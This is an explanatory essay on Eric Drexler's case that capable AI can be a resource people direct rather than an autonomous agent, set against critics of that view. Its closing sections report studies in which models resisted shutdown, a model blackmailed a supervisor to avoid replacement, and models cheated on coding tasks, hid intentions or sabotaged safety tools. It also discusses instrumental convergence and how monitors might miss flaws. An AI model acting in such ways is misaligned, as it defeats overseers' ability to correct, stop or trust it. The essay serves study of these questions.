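# Eric Drexler's argument in AI Prospects that AI agency is optional

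## Drexler, his newsletter and the picture of AI he disputes

Eric Drexler argues that very capable AI can be a resource that people direct and need not be an autonomous agent, meaning a system that persistently pursues its own goals across tasks. He grants that people could still build dangerous autonomous agents.

Eric Drexler, an American engineer born in 1955, is best known for his work on nanotechnology. His popular book *Engines of Creation* and the graduate-level *Nanosystems*, which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, present the idea of atomically precise manufacturing, in which nanoscale machines build things by steering molecules into place. According to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* entry, he later turned to AI risk and became a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. *About the Author*, the biography on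 his newsletter's site, lists his current post at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation.

Drexler's newsletter, *AI Prospects: Toward Global Goal Alignment*, began around the start of 2024. By 31 March of that year it had subscribers, to whom he sent *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*. In his statement of purpose he proposed to recast artificial general intelligence "in terms of extensible capabilities rather than anthropomorphic entities". The posts also cover software reliability, arms races and ways for rival states to check on one another. By mid-January 2026 Drexler had brought 27 articles together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He had Anthropic's model Claude pick out and summarise the core ideas of the series, then steered the drafts and edited the result, which is roughly how he recommends that people work with AI.

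### The superintelligent agent

Drexler disputes the long-standing picture of superintelligence as a single machine with a purpose. In his 2023 essay on his open agency model, he calls this machine a unitary agent, a single system that holds the goals, makes the plans and carries them out. People who reason from this picture usually assume that the agent's goals are internal and include a drive for power. They also assume that its plans are internal, perhaps unreadable and so in effect secret, and that its actions may aim at overcoming opposition. On these assumptions, humans face a powerful and possibly deceptive opponent. The usual remedy is to build another powerful agent, or an equivalent collective system, that behaves well and is strong enough to suppress badly behaved agents everywhere in the world.

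Much of the reasoning behind the fear comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might therefore have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi. He then argued for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, because those subgoals help achieve nearly any final goal.

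Once someone switches the pi machine off, it calculates no more digits, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on survival as such. It would also calculate fewer digits if someone rewrote its goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. More computing hardware means more digits, and with good enough technology most matter and energy can become computing hardware. Bostrom concluded that such an agent would in many situations have reason to acquire resources without limit and, if possible, to remove threats to itself, including people. An agent whose goal involved paperclips or grains of sand instead of pi would have the same subgoals.

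Bostrom pictured this space of minds as a graph, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Every point is an agent with some goal. Drexler objects that a highly capable system need not be on the graph at all. He accepts that systems persistently pursuing unbounded goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, but he and his critics disagree about whether capable systems become like that.

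### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. In the software industry, an agent is a system that runs programs, edits files, browses the web and chooses its next step without asking. In much of the literature on AI risk, an agent is a system with goals of its own. One system can be both, but neither description implies the other.

A coding job illustrates the difference. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described it in *Import AI 441*, the January 2026 issue of his newsletter that also covered Drexler's synthesis. Clark asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, to collect almost a decade of his newsletters from his website and make them searchable by meaning. In under an hour, while Clark wrote an essay, the system mapped and copied the site, downloaded the software it needed, converted the texts into the numerical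 form the search requires, and built the search system and an interface for it. The industry would clearly call this system an agent. But Clark set the goal, and the job did not require the system to have a goal of preserving the archive or itself afterward.

The episode doesn't rule out such a goal either, since an autonomous agent with its own reasons to seem useful might have built the same search tool. Finishing a task shows what a system can do, but tells us much less about what, if anything, it would pursue afterwards.

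In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) uses the term "responsive agency" for applying intelligence to a task when prompted or given a role, as the AI did in Clark's archive job. It is easy to move from this to a stronger claim, as Clark does in his essay about the job when he expects soon to have digital helpers "working increasingly of their own free will", for his ends "and theirs". Drexler would say that nothing about the archive job shows that such helpers would have ends of their own.

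"Unitary" and "autonomous" also mean different things. A chess program that plans and plays its own moves is unitary, as is a self-driving car, but the chess program's aims end with the game. Drexler thinks unitary agents may be efficient and harmless for such narrow tasks. He objects to using them for work like building a factory or developing a drug, because they would combine planning, deciding, doing and auditing in one opaque process.

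### From Tool AI to AI services

Drexler was not the first to suggest separating intelligence from agency. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that hoped to build a safe, "Friendly" superintelligent agent. One of his complaints was that the institute had neglected a simpler possibility, now known as Tool AI: AI that supplies information or plans and leaves action to people. (The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an attack on the idea, traces it to an exchange between Karnofsky and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn in 2011.)

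*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints a passage in which Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool. The software scores many possible routes and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another, and the software has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. Karnofsky reduced the contrast between a tool and an agent to two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the runners-up, while the agent carries the action out.

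Karnofsky reasoned that anyone able to write the agent could write the tool instead, since the programs differ only in their last step. He expected this to hold for general AI too, because he suspected that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking one, though he said he was not highly confident of it. By the same reasoning, anyone with a powerful tool could turn it into an agent by changing only the last step. Karnofsky's argument therefore shows that the safer design is available, but not whether people will stick to it.

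Drexler developed his version of the argument in documents he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, then collected as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence belongs to a whole system of services that perform tasks such as translating, designing, monitoring and developing new services. A system that can supply any service on request, including ones nobody has built yet, is generally intelligent in every way that matters to its users. In this model, agents are "a class of service-providing products" that people may order or do without.

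Drexler's argument depends heavily on the service of developing new services. In the older picture, a self-improving agent drives progress by rewriting itself faster and faster. Drexler pointed out that AI research is a collection of human tasks. If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate these, and each advance speeds up the next. The acceleration happens across a research process, and no single system has to modify itself or have the goal of doing so.

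Drexler used translation to show that a system can have great knowledge without ambition. A superb translator might draw on history, psychology, chemistry and engineering, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. If developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, any computation it spends on something else counts against it. He also drew on Bostrom's premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, even a highly intelligent system can have goals with limits on time and resources, and for many of those goals, seizing more hardware or resisting shutdown would be wasted effort.

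The translator example favours his case, since a translator never has to act in the world. Drexler warned in the report that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build and could empower bad actors, and he called for more study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in systems of services. But he judged the incentives to build self-transforming agents "remarkably small", because services could do whatever such an agent could do for its owner.

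### Letting the systems act

By 2023 large language models had arrived, and Drexler reworked the proposal around them in the open agency essay. People prompt generative models with goals, and the models produce many alternative plans, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose. Task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while separate systems monitor the results. He later called this pattern a structured agency architecture. The architecture separates roles, and Drexler added that a large model of any capability could fill any of them.

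This is where he parts company with Tool AI. Karnofsky's software shows you the route and you drive. Drexler's own small example is travel planning, in which AI systems propose itineraries and advise on the choice, and then one of them makes the reservations. He lets AI act, provided that it acts within a bounded task, one with a defined scope, deadline, budget and authority. (Karnofsky had left the door slightly open himself: he allowed a tool some simple, pre-approved actions for gathering data, and more freedom as it proved reliable.)

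Letting the systems act makes the proposal far more useful, and it answers the complaint that a machine that only gives advice will be too slow for much of the work people want done. It also means that for much of the work in an open agency, safety relies on limits on the task, rather than on a person deciding whether to act on each output, as with Tool AI. A great deal therefore depends on whether those limits hold when the task is long and hard.

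### What language models changed

The same year, the researcher Matthew Barnett went back to the 2019 report and found a large gap in it, the omission of foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that developers train once, at great expense, and then adapt cheaply to many uses. The report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Barnett had read it as describing a world in which companies train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest tasks, so that automation spreads slowly through the economy.

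Barnett illustrated the difference with invented figures. If automating each task cost $1 trillion, companies would work through the economy gradually, starting with the most profitable tasks. If $999 billion of that went into a general model instead, and adapting the model to each task cost another $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but each later one would cost only $1 billion. Automation could then happen quickly, and it would depend on the few firms able to pay for the general model. Most AI systems would also be built from a handful of base models, so a flaw in one could appear throughout the economy.

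That last point matters for Drexler because he relies on varied systems to check one another. In the discussion that followed, one critic went further, arguing that copies of GPT-4 shared the same knowledge and much the same values, so they looked more like one agent than a marketplace of services. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and that its copies showed no sign of plotting together. He thought the CAIS model needed an update but that its core might well survive.

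Drexler published a section-by-section reassessment of the report in 2023. He thought the abstract model had held up quite well, although the technology had developed in a direction he had not foreseen. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general technology now translated, summarised, wrote code and answered medical questions. He argued that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can fit a general model to a narrow role with a little extra training or just a prompt.

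That keeps the services model workable but weakens its case for safety. The translator of 2019 was safe partly because developers had optimised it only for translation. A general model used as a translator keeps all its other abilities, and people confine it through how they train, prompt and connect it. Drexler saw part of this problem himself. He called the lesson of language models "far from reassuring", since a model that can imitate all sorts of human characters can also imitate a power-hungry one, and so in effect become it.

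He also partly revised his view of the incentives. In 2019 he had seen little reason for anyone to build self-transforming agents. In 2023 he wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though services had made them less valuable. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were worth more than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused agents.

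The most provocative title in the newsletter series is *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which Drexler concedes in the 2026 synthesis "drops important qualifiers, of course". His qualified claim is that training AI to perform tasks does not by default give it drives like those of a living thing, though particular kinds of training, design or economic pressure could.

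## Drexler's case: intelligence as a resource that people direct

Drexler's claim about drives builds on the simpler point that people use the word "intelligence" for two different things. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, an early post in the newsletter, he observes that we call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. A bright child may have few skills, and an adult who can't form new memories because of anterograde amnesia may still be an expert.

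### Learning and doing

Most people learn as they work, and no employer can prevent it. AI developers usually separate the two. They train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Then they freeze the parameters, test the model and deploy it, so the parameters stay the same while the model is in use. To improve the model, developers collect and filter new data, then train and test another version.

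Drexler complains that a vast literature on AI safety assumes machines that modify themselves while in use. People who test such a machine can't be sure how it will behave later, because it may have changed. With a frozen model, people use the same version they tested, and they can control what goes into it.

In his 2023 essay *Role Architectures*, however, Drexler grants that developers can easily remove this advantage by adding long-term memory to a language model. Without such memory, the model starts every conversation from the same parameters and keeps nothing afterwards. But some jobs need lasting records. For example, an engineering system might add its designs to a shared library. Drexler would keep these records in a form that people can read and audit, though he says this may reduce capability and leaves open by how much. He also describes how memory could arise by accident, if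 a company lets its model read the internet, users post the model's answers online, and the model later reads them.

Freezing a model also preserves its faults, including any harmful tendencies it learned in training. Developers have to find those tendencies through testing.

### A pool of models

Developers can copy a model and run it millions of times on thousands of machines. They can connect a vision model to a language model and a vehicle controller, or set up one model to pass work to others. Drexler sees a great deal of intelligence in these systems, but no individual it belongs to. He calls it "a pool of resources", and thinks people talk about "the AI" only because they are used to finding intelligence in individual people.

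In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler describes systems in which some models direct others with narrower specialities. He pictures human knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by specialised fields, each with its own core. He thinks dividing work among models suits this structure, with even a generalist model having a specialised role.

A pool of models can also improve without any one of them rewriting itself, as Drexler had argued in 2019. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he describes how researchers once had to work out by hand, for each family of models, the formulas for adjusting the parameters during training. Theano, a software library, and its successors automated this work and opened the field to many more people. Theano made AI research faster without being an agent that could improve itself.

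Some researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Drexler finds this definition too narrow, because writing an insightful answer to a prompt is surely intelligent too. But a good builder mostly achieves clients' goals, so Drexler could probably accept the definition and still argue that intelligence can serve goals set by other people.

Still, a pool of models could contain autonomous agents. Developers can copy an agent as easily as a translation model, and all the copies might share the same goals. Drexler therefore also needs to argue that the models would not have goals of their own.

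### What training selects for

Drexler points to the difference between training and evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms by whether they survive to reproduce. Every ancestor of every living animal, going back billions of years, lived long enough to do so. Abilities such as memory and reasoning developed because they served survival and reproduction. Survival is therefore a foundational drive in animals, and it shaped their whole organisation.

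As Drexler describes it, training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce errors on a set of tasks. Researchers then select the architectures that learn efficiently, the training procedures that reliably produce useful systems and the datasets that lead to the behaviour they want. None of these steps rewards a model for keeping itself in existence.

Failure also has different consequences in evolution and in AI training. An animal that dies young passes nothing on, but when a half-trained model performs badly, the training process uses its errors to calculate how to improve it. Good ideas can also spread between unrelated AI systems, because a laboratory can adopt a rival's published design immediately, whereas bats will never acquire the wings of birds.

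Drexler concludes that training normally produces systems with responsive agency, like the one that did Clark's archive job. Such a system can reason about goals and act toward them while it works, without having survival or anything else as a foundational goal.

This makes a built-in survival drive less likely, but it doesn't rule out goals that arise as by-products. Animals want many things besides offspring because wanting those things helped their ancestors reproduce. Training a model on tasks might likewise make it want things that help with those tasks. Drexler allows for such cases, which he calls "contingent agency", meaning goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that arises from particular training, design or economic conditions.

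Drexler expects more complex work to require some continuity, such as accumulated skills and a lasting picture of the world. But he thinks knowledge can last without a lasting individual, as in fleet learning, where many copies of a system share what each has encountered. For instance, if one delivery robot in a fleet slipped on an icy ramp, the developers could add the incident to their training data and send an updated model to every robot. Even if they then scrapped the robot that slipped, the others would retain what was learned from it.

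Drexler's closest comparison for AI is with domestic animals. People bred dogs for work and companionship, cattle for docility and milk, and horses for strength and trainability. Many of these traits would be a handicap in the wild. Dairy cows, for example, give far more milk than their ancestors did but need people to manage them. People likewise keep and develop the AI systems they find useful.

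The comparison with animal breeding fits how AI systems are selected better than it fits the result. Cows and dogs still want to eat, avoid pain and stay alive, because breeders started with wild animals that already had those drives. AI has no such ancestor, which helps Drexler's case, though language models can imitate people who have those drives.

### Intelligence without a goal of its own

Drexler writes in the same post that intelligence and goals are "orthogonal dimensions", meaning that they can vary independently. Bostrom's similar-sounding orthogonality thesis, about intelligence and final goals, concerns what an intelligent agent might want, while Drexler is writing about whether an intelligent system must want anything.

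A person can accept either claim and reject the other. They might agree with Bostrom that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips or the digits of pi, but think it must care about something. Or they might agree with Drexler that a brilliant system could have no goals of its own, but think that any brilliant system that did have goals would come to choose good ones.

Drexler stresses that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies to systems that act on final goals, and that many people who repeat it drop this condition and apply it to anything sufficiently intelligent. A language model can explain why a machine devoted to calculating pi would resist being switched off, but the explanation doesn't give the model a reason to resist.

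### Dividing the work

Even if capable models have no agenda, people need a way to use them for large and risky projects. Drexler models his answer on human organisations. No one person understands every part of a spacecraft that reaches the Moon or runs the whole project. Planning teams work out alternatives, leaders choose among them, other teams carry out defined pieces of the work, and monitors report problems. Such organisations rely on authority, delegation, accountability and review, and don't need to control what their members privately think or hope for. A structured agency architecture is the same arrangement with AI systems in many of the roles.

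Drexler has named drug development as a suitable project but hasn't worked through the steps. Suppose a public health agency wants a pill for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Its officials set the goal, budget, deadline and other conditions, such as a low price, and give them to several models, each of which drafts a plan. One plan might be to test existing drugs against the disease, and another to design a new molecule that blocks an enzyme the bacterium needs. At this stage the plans are only documents, and the officials will discard most of them.

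Other models check the plans for faults. One might flag that the new molecule could be toxic because human cells contain a similar enzyme. Another might flag an unrealistic timetable for clinical trials. The officials use these criticisms to compare the plans. They choose the new molecule, but ask for earlier toxicity tests and approve only the laboratory stage. In Drexler's scheme, people still choose among the options that AI systems evaluate and explain.

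One system then designs 200 candidate molecules, and another controls the laboratory robots that make and test them. The second system has a budget for those tests but no authority to start testing on animals. Separate assessment systems compare the results with the plan and report that the best candidates kill the bacterium but break down in the stomach. The officials could order a redesign, go back to the plan for testing existing drugs, or accept an injection instead of a pill.

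Switching from the pill to an injection would change the goal. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or change its goals, and they worry that a capable agent would resist. Drexler thinks this problem doesn't arise when the plan already includes ways to revise it. That is convincing as long as none of the models has its own goal of making the pill, which depends on what training produces.

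Drexler wants an arrangement that can tolerate models that "usually do approximately what we want" and sometimes make serious mistakes. A planning model has to write out its plan so that other systems can follow it, which gives people something to inspect. Critics can reject a plan if it is poorly explained. People approve the work in small steps, so a single bad proposal or action should do limited damage.

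Some people dismiss the idea of using powerful AI to control powerful AI because they expect all the systems to conspire and rebel. Drexler replies that their roles put the systems in opposition, since planners compete and critics and monitors look for errors. Developers can also train the systems differently and restrict communication between them.

Barnett's point about shared flaws applies here if the same model fills every role, as Drexler allows. If the model that designed the tuberculosis drug learned from faulty toxicity data, a copy working as critic learned from the same data and could approve a dangerous molecule without colluding.

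Clark reviewed Drexler's synthesis and thought much of the proposal sensible. He saw building institutions for AI as one of the best defences against people losing control of their future. He argued that the less of this work people do beforehand, the more the character of the AI systems will influence what people think is best.

### Strong models in limited roles

Drexler expects a smarter system to do better in each role. He seeks safety by limiting what a system may do and spend, rather than by using many models too weak to cause trouble. In the drug project, the system running the laboratory might know more biology than any person alive and still have no authority to start an animal trial.

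Drexler also allows for models that think about large, long-term problems. A model can write a twenty-year plan in an afternoon, and it doesn't have to spend the next twenty years pursuing it.

In *Role Architectures*, Drexler argues that even if one model could do the whole job, people would have little reason to forgo the transparency and safety of separate roles, since the same model could design the arrangement and fill every role. He expects the extra checking to be inexpensive by the standards of human organisations, because people would pay for computing time rather than salaries.

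Machine-learning researchers often object to elaborate designs by citing "the bitter lesson", the observation that simple, general methods have repeatedly beaten complicated ones. Drexler answers that the lesson concerns how to build models. People can train one general model by a simple method and still use it in a complicated workflow, just as a general education prepares people for very different jobs.

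### Systems that please too well

Drexler says the architecture reduces risk without eliminating it. His post on why AI systems don't want anything leaves out detailed designs, including how the roles would work in organisations of different sizes and how they would handle particular failures. He also defers the question of whether a system that imitates beings with feelings might come to have a welfare of its own.

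The danger Drexler emphasises most comes from the selection he compares to breeding. People select AI systems that are useful and pleasing, but what pleases people can harm them. Social media companies optimised their algorithms for engagement, and in Drexler's account the results included addiction and polarisation. The algorithms had no goals of their own and did what the companies had selected them to do. Drexler fears more capable systems could damage people's judgement, abilities and values in the same way, and he considers this no less worrying than an AI that fights for survival.

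In *Role Architectures* he adds that people domesticated tobacco as well as corn. Tobacco spread around the world because people wanted it, and AI systems that people find appealing will spread too. This complicates his argument about selection. Training may never reward a model for surviving, but companies keep popular products and drop unpopular ones, so the market still selects for popularity. Popular systems won't necessarily have a goal of surviving, just as tobacco has none, but they could become very good at keeping their users.

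His architecture faces this danger too. The officials in the drug project depend on models to explain their options. If developers selected those models for satisfying users, the officials may hear that the plan they already liked is best. Adding more critics would help only if developers had selected them for something other than approval.

### The complaint that it is too vague

Some readers doubted that "a resource, not an entity" means anything definite when they commented on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by the AI strategy writer Owen Cotton-Barratt, on the forum LessWrong. One called the phrase "Ryle-inspired pseudo-philosophy", after Gilbert Ryle, the British philosopher who argued against treating the mind as a kind of thing. The same commenter questioned what the phrase had to do with Drexler's next claim, that people can direct superintelligent AI through structured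 workflows. The comments also included complaints about "vague big metaphors" that explained no mechanism.

These readers were discussing the 2026 synthesis, and their complaint is largely fair as criticism of that text. Drexler compresses the whole series into a few pages and leaves most of the reasoning to the notes and links. Cotton-Barratt accepted that it was a poor place to start and changed his recommendation. The earlier posts explain the phrase more precisely. Developers can separate learning from doing, copy and combine models, and train a model without giving it goals of its own. People can therefore assign models to roles in a workflow, which is the connection the reader missed.

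Cotton-Barratt had already defended Drexler more broadly in the guide itself. He explained that Drexler wants readers to see the range of things people could build, so that they can choose better, and is not predicting how people will build AI or quite prescribing how they should. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people who dismiss Drexler's ideas replace them with some simpler claim. But he also lists important questions that Drexler says little about, such as when people would want agents even if they had plenty of powerful AI without agency.

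This defence suits the structured agency architecture, which people can choose whether to use. It helps less with Drexler's claim that training produces responsive agency by default, because that claim is about how AI systems tend to turn out, and the behaviour of actual systems could prove it wrong.

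## Do capable systems come to pursue goals of their own?

People who fear that capable AI will turn against its makers usually rely on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as survival. The argument assumes that resources and continued existence help an agent achieve almost any final goal, that the AI system acts on a final goal, and that this goal is lasting and open-ended, so the system can always use more time and hardware. If these premises are true, the system has a reason to protect itself and gather resources, whatever its goal is.

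Drexler accepts the reasoning but denies that high capability alone makes a system act on a final goal or gives it an open-ended one. In a note to his post on why AI systems don't want anything, he treats final goals as long-term by definition. A system doing an assigned job therefore has no final goal in his sense, however skilfully it works. But a critic can accept this definition and still ask whether a short-term goal gives a system the same subgoals for a short time.

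The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) challenges even the premise about resources and survival in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He points out that an agent may have several goals at once, and survival might serve one of them but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would also badly set back many goals. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know its goals and how much weight each has. Drexler's argument doesn't depend on this objection, since he already grants that an agent with unbounded goals would be dangerous.

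### Where contingent agency comes from

Drexler's argument about selection concerns foundational drives. He accepts that AI systems may still try to preserve themselves through contingent agency, and he lists four sources of such agency.

In reinforcement learning, developers let a model act and then adjust its parameters using a reward based on how well it did. Drexler thinks people misread what the reward does. It changes the model during training, but it isn't something the model receives. Training a system to win a game therefore doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

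Another source is imitation. Language models learn from text by and about people who value their lives, seek power and make long-term plans, and a model can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts them. Drexler expects such patterns to be easier to change than a foundational drive, because they depend on context. Developers can also design a system to maintain a goal, such as by storing an aim and giving it back to the model every morning. Finally, he warns of economic pressure on AI systems and the companies that run them.

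The distinction matters to Drexler because developers can reduce contingent risks through better training, design and governance, whereas a drive that had shaped the whole system would be much harder to remove. But while the distinction helps explain where a behaviour comes from and how to fix it, it is little help in judging how harmful or common the behaviour is. A model that learned from science fiction to resist shutdown could do as much damage as one with a survival instinct. Contingent behaviours may also be common, since language models learn from human writing and developers routinely use reinforcement learning.

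### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised under its earlier name in 2012, argued more directly against separating capability from goals in 2023. People had been asking when those who predicted goal-driven AI would admit that language models didn't seem to want much. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long, difficult projects, and that this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

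Soares reasoned that long projects keep running into obstacles, so a system that completes them has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to its original target. He called this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and made no claim about feelings. He borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

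Soares added that the system's target might not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented birth control. If an AI system likewise acquired a mix of aims that correlated with good performance in training, it might pursue those aims instead of its assignment. A person trying to switch it off would then be an obstacle to those aims.

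Soares had argued elsewhere that the full plan for something like biological research is too big to write down, because every experimental result could send the work in a new direction. This challenges Drexler's idea that a plan is only a document. In the tuberculosis project, the officials can't approve in advance a response to every possible laboratory result, so someone, or some system, has to keep thinking as the results come in.

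The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares was using "want" in two ways. If a system can propose good strategies for achieving one thing, adapt them when obstacles appear, and do equally well when asked how to achieve something else, then the person writing the prompt controls what it "wants". The usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants, and a system's skill at overcoming obstacles doesn't show that they can't.

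A defender of Soares answered that wanting whatever the prompt specifies would be very safe but would still count as wanting. If wanting means only that, Drexler has little to dispute, because responsive agency already includes pursuing an assigned goal despite obstacles. The disagreement is over Soares's further claim that the system will end up pursuing some other target. Soares admitted that he had supported this claim with "even less argument". Human evolution shows that a system can end up pursuing a different target, but not how often this happens when developers can test and retrain a model.

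Christiano's reply also has a limit, because a developer could take a model with no lasting goals and write a program that asks it, every minute for a year, for the next step towards the same objective. The model would only be answering questions, but together with the program it would behave like a persistent agent. The persistence would be in a program that people can read and stop, which is better than having it hidden in the model's parameters, but people would still have to decide to stop it.

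### The component that does the hard part

Soares has also criticised Drexler's services model directly, arguing that if people divide AI into separate services, either none of them has the kind of intelligence that matters, or one has enough of it to bring back the whole problem of making it safe.

Drexler doesn't limit the intelligence of the components, so he has to deal with the second possibility. In the tuberculosis project, the system that designs molecules has to discover something no chemist knows. If it had a goal of its own, it could serve that goal through its designs without controlling a laboratory robot. Other models would check the designs and people would approve the work in stages, but they might miss a flaw that involved chemistry nobody yet understood. Separate roles limit what such a system can do directly, but they can't guarantee that its advice is honest. Drexler relies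 instead on his claim that training can produce great expertise without a hidden agenda.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers have enough control over training to ensure this. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and that training for effectiveness tends to make them "more driven". They argue that longer tasks require more initiative, and cite the research organisation METR, which found that the length of tasks AI could complete grew exponentially. They also cite Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming problems without being asked to and, according to users, hid the cheating. Training rewards any cheating that developers fail to catch.

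Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) explains that the book argues we can reason about advanced AI as though it had desires, even if it has none.

The cheating is good evidence that training can produce behavior that neither users nor developers intended. It is weaker evidence of an autonomous agent, because a model that cheats to pass a test is still trying to pass the test it was given. For Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to hold, the drive must carry over from one task to the next or become directed at some goal outside the task.

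### Whether a deadline helps

Drexler argued in his 2019 report that seizing hardware or resisting shutdown would be wasted effort for many goals with limits on time and resources. A simple calculation shows to what extent this is true.

Suppose a system has until Friday to finish a job and succeeds 90% of the time if nobody interrupts it. If there is a 20% chance that someone will stop it first, causing the job to fail, its overall chance of success is 80% of 90%, or 72%. Preventing the interruption would raise that to 90%. Even if the effort reduced its chance by five percentage points, the result would be 85%, still well above 72%.

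The deadline limits the incentive but doesn't remove it. Nothing that happens to the system after Friday affects whether it succeeds. It might have a reason to obtain an extra computer if that would make success more likely, but not to fill a continent with them. Drexler is right that bounded tasks lack the unlimited scope of Bostrom's examples. But they can still produce smaller versions of the same subgoals, and a system could do serious harm before the deadline.

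Drexler answers that a plan can include its own revision. That works only if the system's criterion for success also includes revision. If developers score the system only on whether it finishes the original job, a scheduled review is just another point at which someone might stop it from finishing.

Counting an orderly stop as a complete success would create the opposite problem, because the system would have a reason to get itself stopped. It would succeed 90% of the time if it prevented the interruption and 92% if it left the interruption alone (72% from finishing the job and 20% from stopping when told), but 100% if it made sure that someone always stopped it. To make the system indifferent, developers would have to value a stop at exactly 0.9 of a success, which is the system's chance of finishing the job if uninterrupted. They would have to find the right value again for every job.

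The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a general version of this result, which Thorstad sets out. Under certain conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a shutdown if it prefers what it expects after one. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button to get them.

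Drexler's proposal therefore needs systems that follow a rule about conduct: work on the current instructions, within the authority given, and don't interfere with anyone who wants to change them. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but that preference can change once Thorstad asks. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly argues that the motivations that matter most are those that lead an AI to reject "rogue" actions, rather than those about long-term outcomes. Including revision in a plan doesn't give a model such motivations, so developers have to produce them through training and then find out whether they succeeded.

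### What models have done

In the most detailed experiment on shutdown that Thorstad examines, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

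The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they told it to give shutdown priority over everything else.

A team at Google DeepMind later clarified the instructions further by telling three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team said it would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. A model with a strong survival goal should have resisted more when told this. The result is consistent with the models trying to finish the maths problems after receiving conflicting instructions. Thorstad also notes that the experiment covered a single, harmless task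 and that most of the resistance came from one model. Still, a stop instruction is a poor safeguard if it works only when worded the right way.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment is harder to explain as confusion. Researchers gave the company's model Claude Opus 4 access to fictional company emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The Jerusalem Post reported that blackmail and similar misconduct appeared in up to 96% of the scenarios tested, most often when the model faced replacement or a conflict between goals. It also reported that other companies' models behaved similarly.

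Gulf News reported in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic later said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The company also said it had eliminated the behaviour in newer models. If so, this largely fits Drexler's account of contingent agency, because the models learned the behaviour by imitation and better training removed it. But the wider problem persisted in later simulated case studies, where Anthropic describes models acting on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human colleague.

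Reinforcement learning has also produced worrying results. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real programming tasks. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. Drexler can attribute this behaviour to a source he already lists. It still counts against his optimism about what training produces by default, because the tasks were ordinary programming and the bad behaviour spread well beyond them.

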